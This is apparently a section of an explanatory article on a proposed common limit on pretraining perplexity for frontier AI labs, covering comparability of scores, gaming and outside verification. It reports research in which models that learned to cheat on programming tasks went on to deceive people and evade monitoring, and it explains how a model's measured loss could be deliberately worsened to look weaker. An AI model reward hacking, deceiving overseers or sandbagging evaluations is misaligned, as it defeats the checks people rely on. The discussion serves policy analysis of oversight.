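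One danger is reward hacking, as with the cleaning robot that closes its eyes. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Sina column, cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and avoid monitoring. A pretraining limit could therefore slow one source of progress while making labs rely more on a riskier one. Labs could also use the wait to improve their training methods, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out, and then catch up quickly once the limit rose.

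Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki had not proposed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki himself named progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing labs as problems. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. The two companies' scientists disagree more about how much weight a limit should put on loss than about whether to track it.

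### Comparing the labs' scores

A common limit has to mean the same thing at every lab, and perplexity scores are not yet comparable between labs. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and one company's code may be easier to predict. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which affects their scores. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first model has a perplexity of 4 and the second has 2.

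Davidmanheim (2026) argued in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. OpenAI staff replied that correcting for this was not hard. One way is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Testing every model on the same text would remove differences due to the test text, if labs could not train on it.

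According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks the slopes of the labs' curves are already comparable, even though the levels are not. The labs could therefore start with a common speed limit. If each agreed to lower its loss by no more than 0.05 a year on its own test, OpenAI would have to slow to about a third of its recent rate. The rule would not cover reinforcement learning, and it would favour the leading labs over those behind them.

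### Making the score hard to game

Under a perplexity limit, unlike on most tests, a lab would want its model to look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that would score poorly because it never uses the letter "Z".

A similar trick could change the score a lot. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer makes it assign a one-in-a-million probability to a token that makes up 1% of the test. That token then contributes about 0.14 to the average, and the loss rises to about 0.83. The model would appear as far from the limit as a much weaker one, but would lose little useful ability.

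Davidmanheim thought most other measures would be easier to game than the perplexity of a pretrained model, unless a lab deliberately sabotaged its score on a known test. Testers could make that harder by using many kinds of secret texts and looking for strange patterns in the errors. They could also combine measures. For example, a rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. A lab would then have to disguise both its loss and its capability score, but the labs would also have to negotiate two limits.

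### Checking from outside

Each lab currently calculates its own loss, so its rivals have to take the result on trust. Outsiders cannot easily check it from a finished product, because the loss is measured on the pretrained model, which later training changes. An independent evaluator would need access to the pretrained model inside the lab, and some assurance that the lab had not substituted a weaker one.

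One advantage of loss is that a lab can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, often well before release. A verified score could therefore shorten the period of secrecy that makes cheating attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It would not reveal a sudden improvement from later reinforcement learning, so evaluators would have to keep testing the model.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed other measures in September: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. Anthropic planned to have embedded evaluators from several organisations check the figures. The measure of computing power is close to what Gan's common rule would limit. It has its own loophole, because a lab could describe research as customer service, particularly if its researchers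 use the same AI agents as its customers.

Evaluators would also have to judge whether a lab had met the milestone for going further. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that nobody yet has a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If labs agreed on a limit but not on what would count as evidence, the first lab to reach the limit could declare its safeguards adequate and carry on.
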